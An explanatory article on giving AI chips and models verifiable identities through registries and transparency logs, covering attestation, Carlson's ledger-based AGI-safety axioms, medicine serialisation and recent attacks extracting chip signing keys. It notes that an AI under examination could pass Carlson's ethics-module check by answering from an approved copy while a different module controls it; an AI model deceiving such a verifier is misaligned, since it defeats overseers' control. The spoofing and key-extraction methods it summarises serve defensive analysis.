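# Identifying the chips, models and data of an AI system through a shared ledger

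## What is the proposal, and what does checking an identity involve?

An AI system consists of parts that different organisations make and run, including processor chips, servers, the trained model and its training data. Component identification gives each part an identifier, which is a unique number or code, and records facts about the part in a registry that others can consult. In 2019 Kristen Carlson, a researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School, proposed doing this for the critical components of advanced AI. Instead of a central office, the proposal uses a shared ledger, a record that several parties can read and no single party can alter unnoticed. Industry has long experience with numbering things, but it is harder to give people who rely on a number some reason to think that it belongs to the part in front of them.

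Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient records. A supplier runs the model in a data centre that nobody from the hospital has visited. The contract names the model and its version, cites a safety test by an independent laboratory, and lists the serial numbers of the chips that will run the model. What would the hospital have to check before it sends any records?

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) mentions a similar case, in which a healthcare system refuses to send electronic records to a machine not known to be in a good state. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. It describes how such a refusal could work and includes most of what the hospital needs.

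### Hashes, signatures, certificates and attestation

A language model is stored as a set of files holding billions of numbers. The laboratory can run the files it tested through a hash function, which reduces them to a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the input produces a very different hash, so anyone with a set of files and the laboratory's hash can check whether they are the files the laboratory tested. But the hospital has no files to check, only a hash from the supplier, who could have copied it from the laboratory's report.

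The hospital also wants to know that the report really came from the laboratory, so the laboratory adds a digital signature. The laboratory holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It computes the report's hash and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature. The hospital then uses the public key to check the signature against the report. The check succeeds only if the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text, so it fails if somebody has changed a test score or the model's hash. However, the signature doesn't prevent the supplier from attaching the genuine signed report to a service that runs something else.

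The hospital also needs to know who owns the public key. A certificate is a signed statement by an issuer that a given key belongs to a given name. In the common X.509 format, it contains a version and serial number, the signing algorithm, the issuer, a period of validity, the name of the key's owner and the key itself. The hospital can check the issuer's signature with the issuer's own public key, which may have a certificate from another issuer, and so on. This chain has to end at a key that the hospital accepted on other grounds and stored, which Birkholz and colleagues call a trust anchor.

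So far the hospital has only examined documents. To learn something about the machine it needs attestation, a signed statement, made by hardware, of what the hardware is and what software it has loaded. In a typical design it goes like this:

1. The maker puts a secret key inside the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, code in read-only memory hashes the next program before handing over to it. That program hashes the operating system, which can in turn hash the applications.
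3. The hospital sends an unpredictable number.
4. A protected part of the machine signs that number together with the hashes.
5. The hospital, or a specialist service working for it, checks the signature against the maker's certificate, checks that the number is the one it just sent, and compares the hashes with a list of values known to be good.

Birkholz and colleagues call the machine the attester, whoever appraises its statement the verifier, and the hospital the relying party, which decides what to allow based on the result. The verifier may give its result to the machine to present like a passport, or the hospital may forward the machine's statement to the verifier, as an employer requests a background check.

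How much the hospital learns depends on how far up the software stack the hashing goes. If it stops at the operating system, the attestation can be genuine but contain nothing about the model. To include the model, the software must be written to hash the model's files as it loads them and pass the result to the component that signs the attestation.

### Three links

The hospital's check comes down to three claims, and it needs all of them:

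- Authenticity: the record is authentic.
- Binding: the record belongs to this component.
- Running state: this component is the one running now.

Authenticity depends on the mathematics behind the signatures and on how well people guard their keys. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. One of the company's AI models helped find the attack, which affects no system in production. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They named no algorithm, so the public does not know which signature schemes, if any, are affected. They excluded the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics.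 Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had urged organisations with high-value data to keep to its timetable for adopting post-quantum methods, with the most urgent work finished by January 1, 2031. A registry of AI components would have to remain reliable through several such discoveries, so its operators would need a way to change signature schemes and to re-sign old entries before the old scheme is broken.

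Birkholz and colleagues warn that keys can be compromised at the factory. An attacker who reads the secret keys on their way into the chips, or adds their own public key to the batch that the maker certifies, can forge attestations that pass every later check.

Binding can fail even when the signatures, random number and hashes are all correct. Suppose the supplier keeps the tested model on one server and forwards all of the hospital's challenges to it, but uses a cheaper model on a cheaper machine to answer the queries. The evidence then describes a server that never sees a patient record. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure tie between the evidence and the environment it describes, so that nobody can trick the verifier into accepting claims from a different and perhaps more trustworthy environment.

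A milder failure is to mistake a genuine chip for the right chip. The maker's certificate shows that the key sits in real hardware of a certain make, but not that the chip is one of those in the contract. *RFC 9334* gives the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. To enforce such a rule, the hospital needs something specific to each device, such as a list of the chips' public keys from a trustworthy source.

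The last thing to check is the machine's running state. The random number proves that the machine signed after the hospital asked, but the values it signed may be older, because a machine can take its measurements at start-up, store them, and sign them much later. Even if the chip and the model are the right ones when the machine answers, its state can change a moment later. Birkholz and colleagues treat this last gap as one that a relying party can narrow but never quite close. The hospital can ask every hour or every minute, and has to decide how old an answer it will accept.

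### Carlson's proposal

Carlson came to component codes while looking for ways to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) from harming people. In *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019), Carlson uses AGI to mean AI that surpasses human abilities in general. Carlson went through published lists of ways in which AI could become dangerous and, for each one, looked for measures that would remove the danger or make it less likely. Carlson calls these measures axioms.

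Carlson's February 2019 preprint lists 11 axioms, and the July journal version adds a twelfth, game theory and mechanism design, which involves writing rules under which self-interested parties do best by telling the truth. The preprint had already described this as possibly the most significant axiom missing from the set. Other axioms cover licences for access to AGI technology, ethical rules stored on a ledger, and denying resources to AIs that misbehave. Whether the whole set would make AGI safe is a separate question. Four of the axioms make up the identification scheme: unique codes, the configuration item, identity verification and the audit trail.

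The proposal describes the codes only briefly. The full axiom is "Unique hardware and software ID codes". The preprint's abstract calls for them on "all critical components", the journal's abstract omits "all", and neither version lists which components are critical. The examples are mostly software, particularly algorithms that let an AI learn by itself, collaborate or rewrite its own program.

Carlson models the codes on earlier systems for identifying property. Registrars identify a piece of land by the book and page of its recorded deed. Cars have titles and vehicle numbers, shares have CUSIP numbers (the codes that identify North American securities), and machines have serial numbers. As unique numbers became cheaper to make, the practice spread to ordinary products, first with bar codes and later with radio tags. Carlson sees AI components as the next step in this history.

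The precedents differ a good deal, however, in what links the number to the thing it identifies. A plot of land can't be moved or duplicated. A car maker stamps the vehicle number into metal. A retail bar code usually identifies a kind of product, so every tin of the same soup has the same code, and anyone with a printer can stick that code on a different tin. A copied AI model is identical to the original, including any serial number written into its files, unless the thief deletes that number. A hash would work better because it is computed from the contents of the file. Carlson does not say whether a software code should be a serial number or a hash.

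The configuration item is Carlson's most developed idea about how a component would help identify itself. The term comes from disaster recovery and business continuity planning. Carlson uses it for an algorithm with a set of parameters, stored on the component, that lets a computer and the component detect each other's requirements, set up the connection and report or correct errors. On a ledger, the configuration item becomes a smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically. When an AI system and a component connect, their "handshake" checks those terms. The configuration item must be able to refuse activation or shut the component down if any party to the contract detects a breach.

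The AI system stays off by default. Carlson compares this with the checkpoints in cell division, which block the next stage until the cell has passed its tests. A configuration item could also hold a record of safety testing and a supplier's declaration of conformity, a kind of fact sheet that IBM researchers had proposed for AI services. In the hospital example, the model's configuration item would include the laboratory's report, and the model would not start on a system that broke the terms of use.

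Carlson bases identity verification on the X.509 certificate, keeping its fields but replacing the issuing authority with the ledger, arguing that a single issuer can be compromised by hackers, forgers or bribery. Certificates would expire, so identities would have to be verified again at regular intervals. Carlson's examples of how to establish an identity in the first place are all for humans: facial features, fingerprints, voice and text messages to a phone. The concern is with people who seek access to dangerous technology, and with AIs that might learn to impersonate them. Carlson does not propose an equivalent way to establish the identity of a chip or model.

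The audit trail records on the ledger who used which component. It depends on the codes, as Carlson notes, because an entry has to name what it is about. To show that each axiom is necessary, Carlson lists what would go wrong without it. For the identification scheme the list comes to this:

| Missing part | Main failures that Carlson expects |
|---|---|
| Unique codes | Nobody can restrict access to a component, because nobody can specify it. Nobody can trace a technical or moral failure of an AGI to the component that caused it. |
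| Configuration item | Faulty functioning and wrong settings are harder to detect. Nobody can shut down individual modules. |
| Identity verification | Fraudulent access to secured hardware and software escapes notice, as does an AGI posing as a person or as another AGI. |
| Audit trail | Nobody can track unauthorised use or tell which component failed. Detecting criminal use costs more time and money. |

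The failures in the row on codes all come from having no name for a component. A wrong name causes different problems. If the supplier's cheap model runs under the tested model's code, the hospital can still specify the tested model in its access rule, but the rule will admit the cheap one. If the cheap model then gives harmful advice, investigators who follow the audit trail will end up at a model that had nothing to do with it. Carlson's list doesn't include this problem, which is arguably worse for a relying party than a missing code, since a missing code at least gives some warning.

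### What the paper specifies and what it leaves open

Carlson describes authenticity in the most detail. The proposal lists the certificate's fields, replaces the issuer with the ledger, adds expiry dates and relies on agreement among many validators to keep entries from changing. Someone could start building this part from the description, though what a ledger can and cannot verify needs separate discussion.

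The paper calls for unique codes but gives no method for attaching one permanently to a chip, or for detecting that a file with a given code is not the file the code was issued for. Carlson says in the method section that axioms leave varying amounts of implementation detail for others to specify or develop, and counts the unique codes among the parts "in rapid evolution toward algorithmic implementation". This division of labour is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim, a few pages later, that putting configuration items on a ledger would work by "greatly reducing or eliminating the possibility of unauthorized use". The configuration item is on board the component, so someone who copies a model without it has a copy that does not block unauthorized use, even though the ledger's record of the original is still accurate.

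The paper only partly addresses how to check what is actually running. The handshake, the power to shut a component down and the expiring certificates all assume that identity needs checking again during operation, which is more than a bar code offers. But they also depend on the component reporting accurately about itself, and the paper does not call for hardware attestation, which exists to avoid that dependence. Another axiom suggests a different solution, in which critical software modules would be decentralised applications. The ledger's own network would store and run these programs, so the registered version and the running version would be the same. That could work for small programs. On public blockchains such as Ethereum, though, many computers repeat every step of a program, and it is hard to see anyone paying to run a large language model that way.

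Neither peer reviewer of Carlson's article asked how a code would stay with its component. The only remark on the section about component codes concerns a typing error in its heading. One reviewer wanted clearer objectives, a less confusing structure, the large tables moved to the back, no first person, and more on results and future work. The other asked for an outline at the end of the introduction and a few lines of text under a heading that had none. *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* received the article on June 1, 2019, accepted it on July 3, and published both reviews alongside it.

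Carlson came closer to the problem two years later, in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021). The ledger there holds a reference copy of an AI's ethics module, the part that constrains its behaviour. Before an AI may leave its test environment or use a restricted technology, a smart contract requests its credentials and compares the AI's copy of the module with the reference. If they match, the contract logs the result and grants access.

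The comparison checks whether two programs do the same thing even if their code differs, which matching hashes cannot do. It applies to read-once branching programs, decision diagrams that read each input at most once along any path. Each program is converted into a polynomial in *m* variables. The verifier picks random values for the variables from a finite field with at least 3*m* elements, and accepts if both polynomials give the same result. Two programs that behave differently will pass this test at most one time in three, so the chance that they pass 20 independent rounds is at most about one in 3.5 billion.

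A neural network does not come in that form, so the test is of limited use for present-day models. Carlson's procedure also has the AI under examination do the evaluating, and that AI has a copy of the approved module, as does every AI of its class. It can compute every answer from this copy while a different module controls what it does, and adding more rounds does not solve this problem.

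## What does a shared ledger add, and what can it not vouch for?

Suppose the hospital looks up its supplier's chips in a registry and finds all of them, each with a maker, an owner and a clean history. It now has to trust the registry's operator, who may have added a false entry as a favour to the supplier or deleted one that recorded a theft. Carlson wants to rule this out with a ledger that many computers maintain together. Other methods can do this with fewer resources, and browsers such as Chrome already use one to detect forged website certificates.

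### Four ways to keep the list

The operator of a private database can add, change or delete anything, and outsiders see only the answers to their own queries. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, kept its records this way. In 2011 somebody used a fraudulent DigiNotar certificate for google.com to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Laurie reports in *Certificate Transparency* that the company had known of a break-in for more than a month. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates and may never learn the full number, because DigiNotar had no record of some of them.

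The operator could instead publish the whole list and sign it, so that nobody else could alter it unnoticed. But the operator could still drop an entry and sign the shorter list, and only readers who had saved the earlier version would notice. Few people would download a billion entries every day to check.

A transparency log also has a single operator, who arranges the entries so that a reader can check them without downloading the whole log. Very little data is needed to confirm that an entry is in the log and that everything in yesterday's log is still there.

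Many computers hold copies of a blockchain and agree on its next entries, so it has no single operator. On a public blockchain, anyone who pays the fee can submit an entry.

| | Who can add an entry | Who can hide or change one | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private database | The operator | The operator | Probably nobody outside |
| Signed public list | The operator | The operator, by signing a new version | Readers who kept the old version |
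| Transparency log | The operator, on behalf of those it accepts | The operator, but only by failing readers' checks or showing them different logs | Readers, and outsiders who watch the log |
| Public blockchain | Anyone who pays the fee | A large enough share of the computers, acting together | Everyone who keeps a copy |

A blockchain takes more computation and storage than necessary if the aim is only to make tampering visible. *Transparency Overlays and Applications* (Chase and Meiklejohn, 2016) describes a log-like layer that can sit on top of other systems, and applies it to Bitcoin. With this layer, Bitcoin would not need mining, the deliberately heavy computation its computers use to agree on entries, and users could store one small value instead of the whole chain.

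A blockchain adds resistance to refusal and shutdown. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other chains have had several. This resistance depends on who runs the blockchain. TradeLens, a shipping platform that IBM ran with the container line Maersk, also used one. According to IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020), the platform gave access to data on nearly half of the world's ocean container cargo. In 2022 the two companies announced that they would discontinue it. Maersk said the platform worked but had not achieved full collaboration across the industry or become commercially viable.

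A log run by a single operator would probably be enough for most AI components. The makers of advanced chips and models are few and well known, and if the operator refused a maker's entries, the maker could complain in public. A blockchain makes more sense if rival governments have to share a registry and neither will accept an operator in the other's territory.

### How a hash tree works

Transparency logs use a hash tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979. Suppose a registry has eight entries, one per chip. The operator hashes each entry to get *h1* to *h8*, then hashes neighbouring pairs, so that *h12* is the hash of *h1* and *h2* joined together. Repeating this with the four results gives two hashes, and one more step gives a single hash, the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries.

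```
                     root
              ________|________
             |                 |
           h1234             h5678
          ___|___           ___|___
         |       |         |       |
        h12     h34       h56     h78
        / \     / \       / \     / \
       h1 h2   h3 h4     h5 h6   h7 h8
```

Changing any entry changes its hash, and with it every hash on the path up to the root.

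Now suppose the hospital wants to know whether entry 6 is really in the registry. The operator sends the entry and three hashes, *h5*, *h78* and *h1234*. This is an inclusion proof, and the hospital checks it as follows:

1. It hashes the entry itself to get *h6*.
2. It hashes *h5* and *h6* together to get *h56*.
3. It hashes *h56* and *h78* together to get *h5678*.
4. It hashes *h1234* and *h5678* together and compares the result with the signed root.

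If they match, entry 6 is in the tree. To cheat, the operator would have to find a different entry that leads to the same root, which nobody can do in practice while the hash function is secure. Hash functions can become insecure over time. In 2017 researchers produced two different messages with the same SHA-1 hash, so a registry of long-lived chips may eventually have to rebuild its tree with a newer function.

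Each doubling of the list adds one hash to the proof. Thirty doublings give 1,073,741,824 entries, so the hospital needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, for a list of about a billion entries.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the list. Say the registry had six entries yesterday, and the hospital saved the root, which was the hash of *h1234* and *h56*. Today there are eight entries, and the operator sends *h1234*, *h56* and *h78*. The hospital hashes the first two together and compares the result with yesterday's root. It then hashes *h56* with *h78*, hashes *h1234* with the result, and compares that with today's root. If the operator altered entry 3 overnight, *h1234* has changed, and the operator can't send a single value for it that reproduces both roots.

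These proofs can be somewhat longer. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes a design in which they need at most three hashes per level of the tree, or 2,880 bytes for a billion entries.

### Different lists for different readers

The proofs don't stop an operator from keeping two trees and showing them to different people, which engineers call a split view. The operator could show one tree to the public and another, with a false entry about the supplier's chips, to the hospital. Each tree is internally consistent, so the hospital's checks all succeed.

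The operator must then maintain the deception permanently, because every later root that the hospital accepts must include the false entry. If the hospital ever compares its root with another reader's, the operator's signatures prove the deception. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out that the operator's only remaining excuse is that somebody has taken over its systems.

Most readers will never compare roots, so some logs have witnesses to do it for them. A witness is an independent organisation that stores the last root it saw, checks that the new one extends it, and signs the new one. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* describes one such system, in which the reader's software holds the witnesses' public keys and a quorum rule, which is the number of witness signatures it requires before accepting a proof.

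The number of signatures readers require determines how many witnesses an operator must corrupt to get two conflicting trees accepted. Suppose there are *n* witnesses and readers require *k* signatures. Each tree needs *k* signatures, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses, the operator has to corrupt one if readers require three signatures, and three if they require four. If readers require only two, the operator doesn't need to corrupt any, because it can take each tree to a different pair of witnesses.

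Witnesses don't judge the content of log entries. transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* gives the example of a log for firmware, the software built into devices, where a witness could not tell whether the logged firmware was legitimate. Monitors read the log to find entries that should not be there, and they need to know the facts to recognize them. For example, a chip maker can spot a serial number it never issued, and an AI developer can spot a model that someone else published under its name. Sigstore, a log that some developers use for signed models, also needs monitors to find such entries.

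In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda compares a log without monitoring to backups that nobody restores, and describes a log as a way for the operator to stake its reputation in exchange for time. The hospital may well accept a false entry on Monday. If a monitor finds it on Friday, the operator can't deny having published it, but the patient records have already gone out. A registry used to authorize irreversible actions would therefore benefit from a waiting period between a new entry and its first use.

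These methods have been tested longest on website certificates. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Four logs each signed inconsistent roots, as a dishonest operator's log would. Ayer attributes all four cases to mistakes: one operator reused a key for a test log, another botched a recovery, and a third connected a test system to the live storage of two logs. Only one of the 23 failures came from a security breach. Outsiders are evidently good at noticing inconsistencies, though an operator who wanted to hide one would presumably be harder to catch.

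A tiny error can also ruin a log. In June 2021 Google's monitoring and other observers noticed that a single bit had flipped in the hash of one entry in a log run by the certificate company DigiCert, which held more than 65 million entries. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, explained that repairing the log would require an entry that hashes to the corrupted value, and nobody can compute one. Anyone running a registry of AI components should expect to lose a log now and then. Issuers can prepare for this by registering the same statement in several logs, which the internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, allows.

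### When two items show the same code

A ledger can be internally consistent even when two chips in different data centres show the same code. To expose this, the ledger has to record checks as well as identities, so that a check in one place conflicts with a check in the other. This works only if somebody checks both chips. If people check each chip independently with probability *q*, the chance of catching the pair is *q*², which is 1% when *q* is 10% and 81% when *q* is 90%.

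A forger who reuses one code many times is more likely to be caught. If ten items share a code and people check 10% of items, the chance that they check at least two of the ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%. Copying many codes once each is safer for the forger, but with 100 such codes, the chance that people check both items sharing a code in at least one case is still 63%.

Invented codes are easier to catch, because a single check shows that they aren't on the list. In April 2025 several hundred counterfeit pens of the diabetes drug Ozempic turned up in the US supply chain. *FDA and Novo Nordisk Alert Consumers to Counterfeit Ozempic* (Brown, 2025) reports that they combined a genuine lot number with serial numbers that the manufacturer had never issued. A lot number alone proves little, since every pen in the lot has the same one. When dozens more counterfeits turned up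 later that year, again with an authentic lot number, the US drug regulator, the FDA (2025), told patients to check the position of the text "EXP/LOT" on the label. It was to the left of the expiry date and lot number on the fakes, and above them on genuine pens.

### The European medicines system

Since February 2019, the European Union has required packs of prescription medicine to carry a two-dimensional bar code with a unique identifier, and a seal that shows whether anyone has opened the pack. The manufacturer uploads the identifier to a shared system. The pharmacist scans it when dispensing the pack and checks it out of the system, after which any further scan should raise an alert. EMVO (2025), the non-profit organisation that manages the system at European level, puts the volume at 10 billion packs a year in 31 countries. The system uses linked databases, not a blockchain.

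The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) reports that dispensers were checking out 74% of packs in September 2023. Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update* reports that they were checking out 90.01% by December 2025. If the checks were independent, the chance of catching two packs with the same code would have risen from 55% to 81%. The real chance is probably lower, because forgers can choose where to sell. Most of the falsified medicines that authorities found were outside the legal supply chain, often on unauthorised websites, where nobody scans packs.

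In October 2023 the system detected copied codes. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) warned that wholesalers in the EU and the UK had received fake Ozempic pens with batch numbers, bar codes and serial numbers from genuine packs. When people scanned the packs, the serial numbers showed up as inactive because they had already been checked out, according to ANSM's *L’EMA alerte sur la circulation de stylos Ozempic falsifiés* (2023), a notice from the French regulator. The copying was detected because both the genuine packs and the fakes had been scanned. The EMA had no evidence that any legal pharmacy had dispensed one of the fake pens.

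The scan could not show what was in the pens. EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches* reports that an official laboratory tested suspect pens and found a fast-acting insulin instead of semaglutide, Ozempic's active substance. If the forgers had copied codes from packs still on the shelf, the first scan of a fake would have raised no alert. The alert would have come later, when a patient's genuine pack was scanned.

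False alarms have been the system's main weakness. EMVO's members agreed to aim for an alert rate below 0.05%. In March 2024 seven countries had rates between 0.16% and 1.17%, and in December 2025 the rate for the whole system was 0.08%. If 10 billion packs a year were each scanned once, 0.08% would mean eight million alerts. Yet from 2019 to mid-2024 the EMA recorded only 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicines. The great majority of alerts must therefore be false, even though the EMA's records cover only medicines authorised for the whole EU and the European Commission considers it possible that some cases went undetected. The main causes of false alerts are errors in the manufacturers' uploads, scanner problems, and staff who check out the same pack twice.

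These errors also make copies harder to catch. Some pharmacists told investigators that they skip the check-out because the alerts hold up the queue and annoy patients. Skipped scans lower *q*, and the chance of catching a copy falls with the square of *q*. The problem seems fixable, since FiMVO (2026), the Finnish branch of the system, cut its rate to about one alert per 10,000 verifications in 2025. An AI registry would need similar care with its entries, or data centres would soon learn to ignore it. It would also need a different rule for clashes. A pack is dispensed only once, but a chip may be checked every hour for years, so a copy would show up as something like two distant data centres reporting the same chip at the same moment.

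### True records of false statements

A ledger preserves whatever its users enter, true or false. Allen and colleagues discuss five misconceptions and half-truths about blockchains and AI, including the idea that recording where a model's data came from makes the model trustworthy. They object that recording the data's provenance doesn't prove it. A developer can write that it trained a model only on licensed books, and the blockchain will keep that sentence whether or not anyone has looked at the books. The ledgers that some projects keep for training data have the same limitation.

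They make the same point about records of a model in use. An entry may link a query and its answer to a particular model, but the entry alone doesn't show that the model produced the answer. Even if the record is accurate, knowing which model was used doesn't tell the hospital whether the model is any good.

Allen and colleagues' clearest example comes from photography. Some cameras sign each picture to certify that it came from a physical device. If someone displays an AI-generated image on a good monitor and photographs it with such a camera, the signature and its ledger entry are both valid. The record is correct, but a viewer who takes the picture for a real scene is still wrong. Allen and colleagues do think ledgers are useful for publishing the hashes of freely downloadable models, because users can then check that their copy is unmodified.

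Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 standard that issuers can make false statements, deliberately or by mistake, and that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. Their defence is that the original statement stays on the log with its signature, even if the issuer later registers a correction. If the laboratory in the hospital example invented its safety results, it can't later swap in a more cautious report and claim it was the original. Anyone can also look through the laboratory's earlier statements before deciding whether to believe the next one.

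This gives honest issuers a reason to be careful, but it deters only those with something to lose. DigiNotar was bankrupt less than a month after the false Google certificate came to light, whereas a shell company founded last week could lose little from the same disgrace. A signature identifies a key, not the person who used it, so a thief with the laboratory's key can publish false reports in the laboratory's name. An issuer can also avoid the log or register only its flattering statements. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise relying parties to reject any statement without proof of registration in a log they trust.

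The Ozempic case supports the objection more than the defence. The entries for the copied codes accurately described the genuine packs but not the pens containing insulin. The forgers had only copied the manufacturer's statements, so they had made none of their own that anyone could hold against them. German and Austrian regulators did cite the wholesalers involved for failing to follow required procedures, so some of those who handled the pens were held accountable. But the Commission reports that national authorities can't readily trace a pack's full history across borders, although the regulation entitles them to. Attribution works better for honest mistakes, because a bad upload can be traced to the company that made it.

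### Cost, secrecy and who may write

Running the ledger takes less work than checking the items it lists. Valsorda added a transparency log to a small public service in fewer than 500 lines of code. The EU system handles about 14 billion transactions a year, and most of the effort goes into the scanning. Hospital pharmacies find it an excessive burden to scan packs one by one, and in March 2024 more than a tenth of healthcare institutions had not yet connected. The pharmaceutical companies pay for the system. Its benefit is hard to measure because all the national authorities that answered the Commission's survey thought their supply chains had been safe before it existed. An AI registry would have far fewer items to track, and each would be worth far more, so a check that is too expensive for a box of tablets might be reasonable for a server.

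Secrecy is a harder problem, because a public list of chips and owners would tell competitors how much computing power each company has. Birkholz and colleagues allow issuers to register the hash of a statement instead of its text. This hides a long report but not a serial number, because outsiders can hash every possible number and look for a match. A good graphics card can try all trillion possibilities for a 12-digit number within minutes.

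Valsorda had the same problem with email addresses and solved it with a verifiable random function. This acts like a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Outsiders then have to ask the operator about one item at a time, and the operator can limit how often they ask. The order of entries can still reveal when a company built or signed something. Secrecy also makes monitoring harder, because a journalist or a rival can no longer browse the list for something odd, though a chip maker can still look up its own serial numbers.

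Someone must also decide who may write entries. Under the 2026 standard, the operator has to check each issuer's signature against a list of accepted keys, publish that list and its admission rules as entries in the log, and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the check. The operator sets these rules, and for AI chips would have to specify who may record a sale and who may report a chip as stolen, since a false report of theft could shut down a competitor's servers. Even with a blockchain that anyone can write to, the hospital would still need to get a list of the chip makers' real keys from somewhere, because a stranger could register a maker's serial numbers before the maker does.

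Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacists jointly govern the EU system through their associations, and regulators supervise it. The Commission reports that the associations have clashed over how to use the data, and that their disagreements can block strategic decisions.

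## How can a chip be given an identity that is hard to copy?

A chip's registry entry is useful to the hospital only if the hospital can tell whether the chip in its supplier's server is the one described. The most important chips here are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the computation in training and running AI models. A maker can print or store a serial number, build in a secret key, or measure small manufacturing differences between chips of the same design. Anyone can copy a serial number, but copying a key takes skill and control of the machine. Researchers have copied keys several times since 2025. It is less clear how hard the manufacturing differences are to imitate, because few people have tried.

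### Serial numbers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing restricted GPUs to China. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers on the men's instructions, and that huge numbers of them ended up in China. To satisfy auditors, the men allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. Before an inspection by the Commerce Department, one of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes, while surveillance cameras recorded them.

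Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that this man, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Wally Liaw, another of the accused and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. The third has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

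An inspector can't confirm a chip's identity from its sticker, because the sticker could be on a different chip or a dummy. A serial number stored inside the chip is a little better, because a non-working dummy can't report one. But the number isn't secret, and it reaches the inspector through software that the machine's owner controls. The owner can change that software to report any number, including that of a chip in another location.

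Serial numbers are still useful for indicating which chip a device is supposed to be, but a separate test is needed to confirm it.

### A secret key in the chip

Nvidia fuses a key onto each of its recent data-centre GPUs, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. Every chip has a different key, and Nvidia certifies the matching public key. The hospital can test a claimed serial number with the same exchange as in attestation. It sends the chip a random number, called the challenge, then checks the signed reply and the chain of certificates up to Nvidia's root key. It also checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Any genuine Nvidia GPU would pass these checks, so the hospital also compares the key in the chip's certificate with the one the registry lists for that serial number. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting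 Guide* lists a mismatched challenge and a certificate chain with bad signatures among the reasons verification can fail.

The challenge has to be new each time because a signature stays valid forever. Suppose the hospital always sent the number 4821. The supplier could save the chip's first reply, sell the chip, and send the saved reply whenever the hospital asked again. Choosing a different four-digit number each time would not help much, because there are only 10,000 of them. At one reply per second, the supplier could collect every reply in less than three hours. A random 256-bit number has so many possible values that nobody could store the replies to more than a negligible share of them.

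A thief who steals a key could use the same trick against the revocation check, by saving the answer "not revoked" and presenting it after Nvidia has revoked the certificate. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* therefore describes a separate random number for these queries, which the revocation service must include in its answer. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a different defence for the encrypted messages between a GPU and the rest of its server, in which both ends count the messages. A repeated message no longer matches the count, so the receiver fails to decrypt it.

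AMD, which makes server processors, also ties the key to the version of the chip's firmware, its internal software. An attacker who breaks into an old version should not be able to sign as if the chip were running a new one. Shen and Qin (2026) describe the method in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. The chip starts a chain of values with a secret root seed, *s*₂₅₅, which it hashes to get *s*₂₅₄, then hashes *s*₂₅₄ to get *s*₂₅₃, and so on. Firmware version 5 receives a secret derived from *s*₅, and version 6 receives one derived from *s*₆. Someone who learns *s*₅ can hash it to get *s*₄, but would have to reverse the hash function to get *s*₆. This protects newer versions as long as the root seed stays secret, because anyone who has the seed can compute every value in the chain.

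### What researchers recovered in 2025 and 2026

Two attacks in the autumn of 2025 recovered signing keys from Intel server processors. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, summarises both. TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the parts of a processor that shield a program from the machine's owner. The first attack, WireTap, needed physical access to the server, less than $1,000 of equipment and less than 45 minutes. The researchers then forged attestations that Intel's standard verification software accepted as genuine.

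The second attack, TEE.fail, worked on newer processors at the same cost and took about 15 minutes. The researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also ran GPU workloads outside the protected environment while passing Nvidia's attestation checks for confidential computing. So even if a GPU's own key is safe, the GPU may depend on a processor with a vulnerable key.

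In May 2026, Shen and Qin described how to recover the root seed of AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software, without physical access. With the seed, an attacker can forge a valid attestation for any firmware version. They assume an attacker with full control of the machine's ordinary software, which the hospital's supplier also has. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors to offer this kind of protection.

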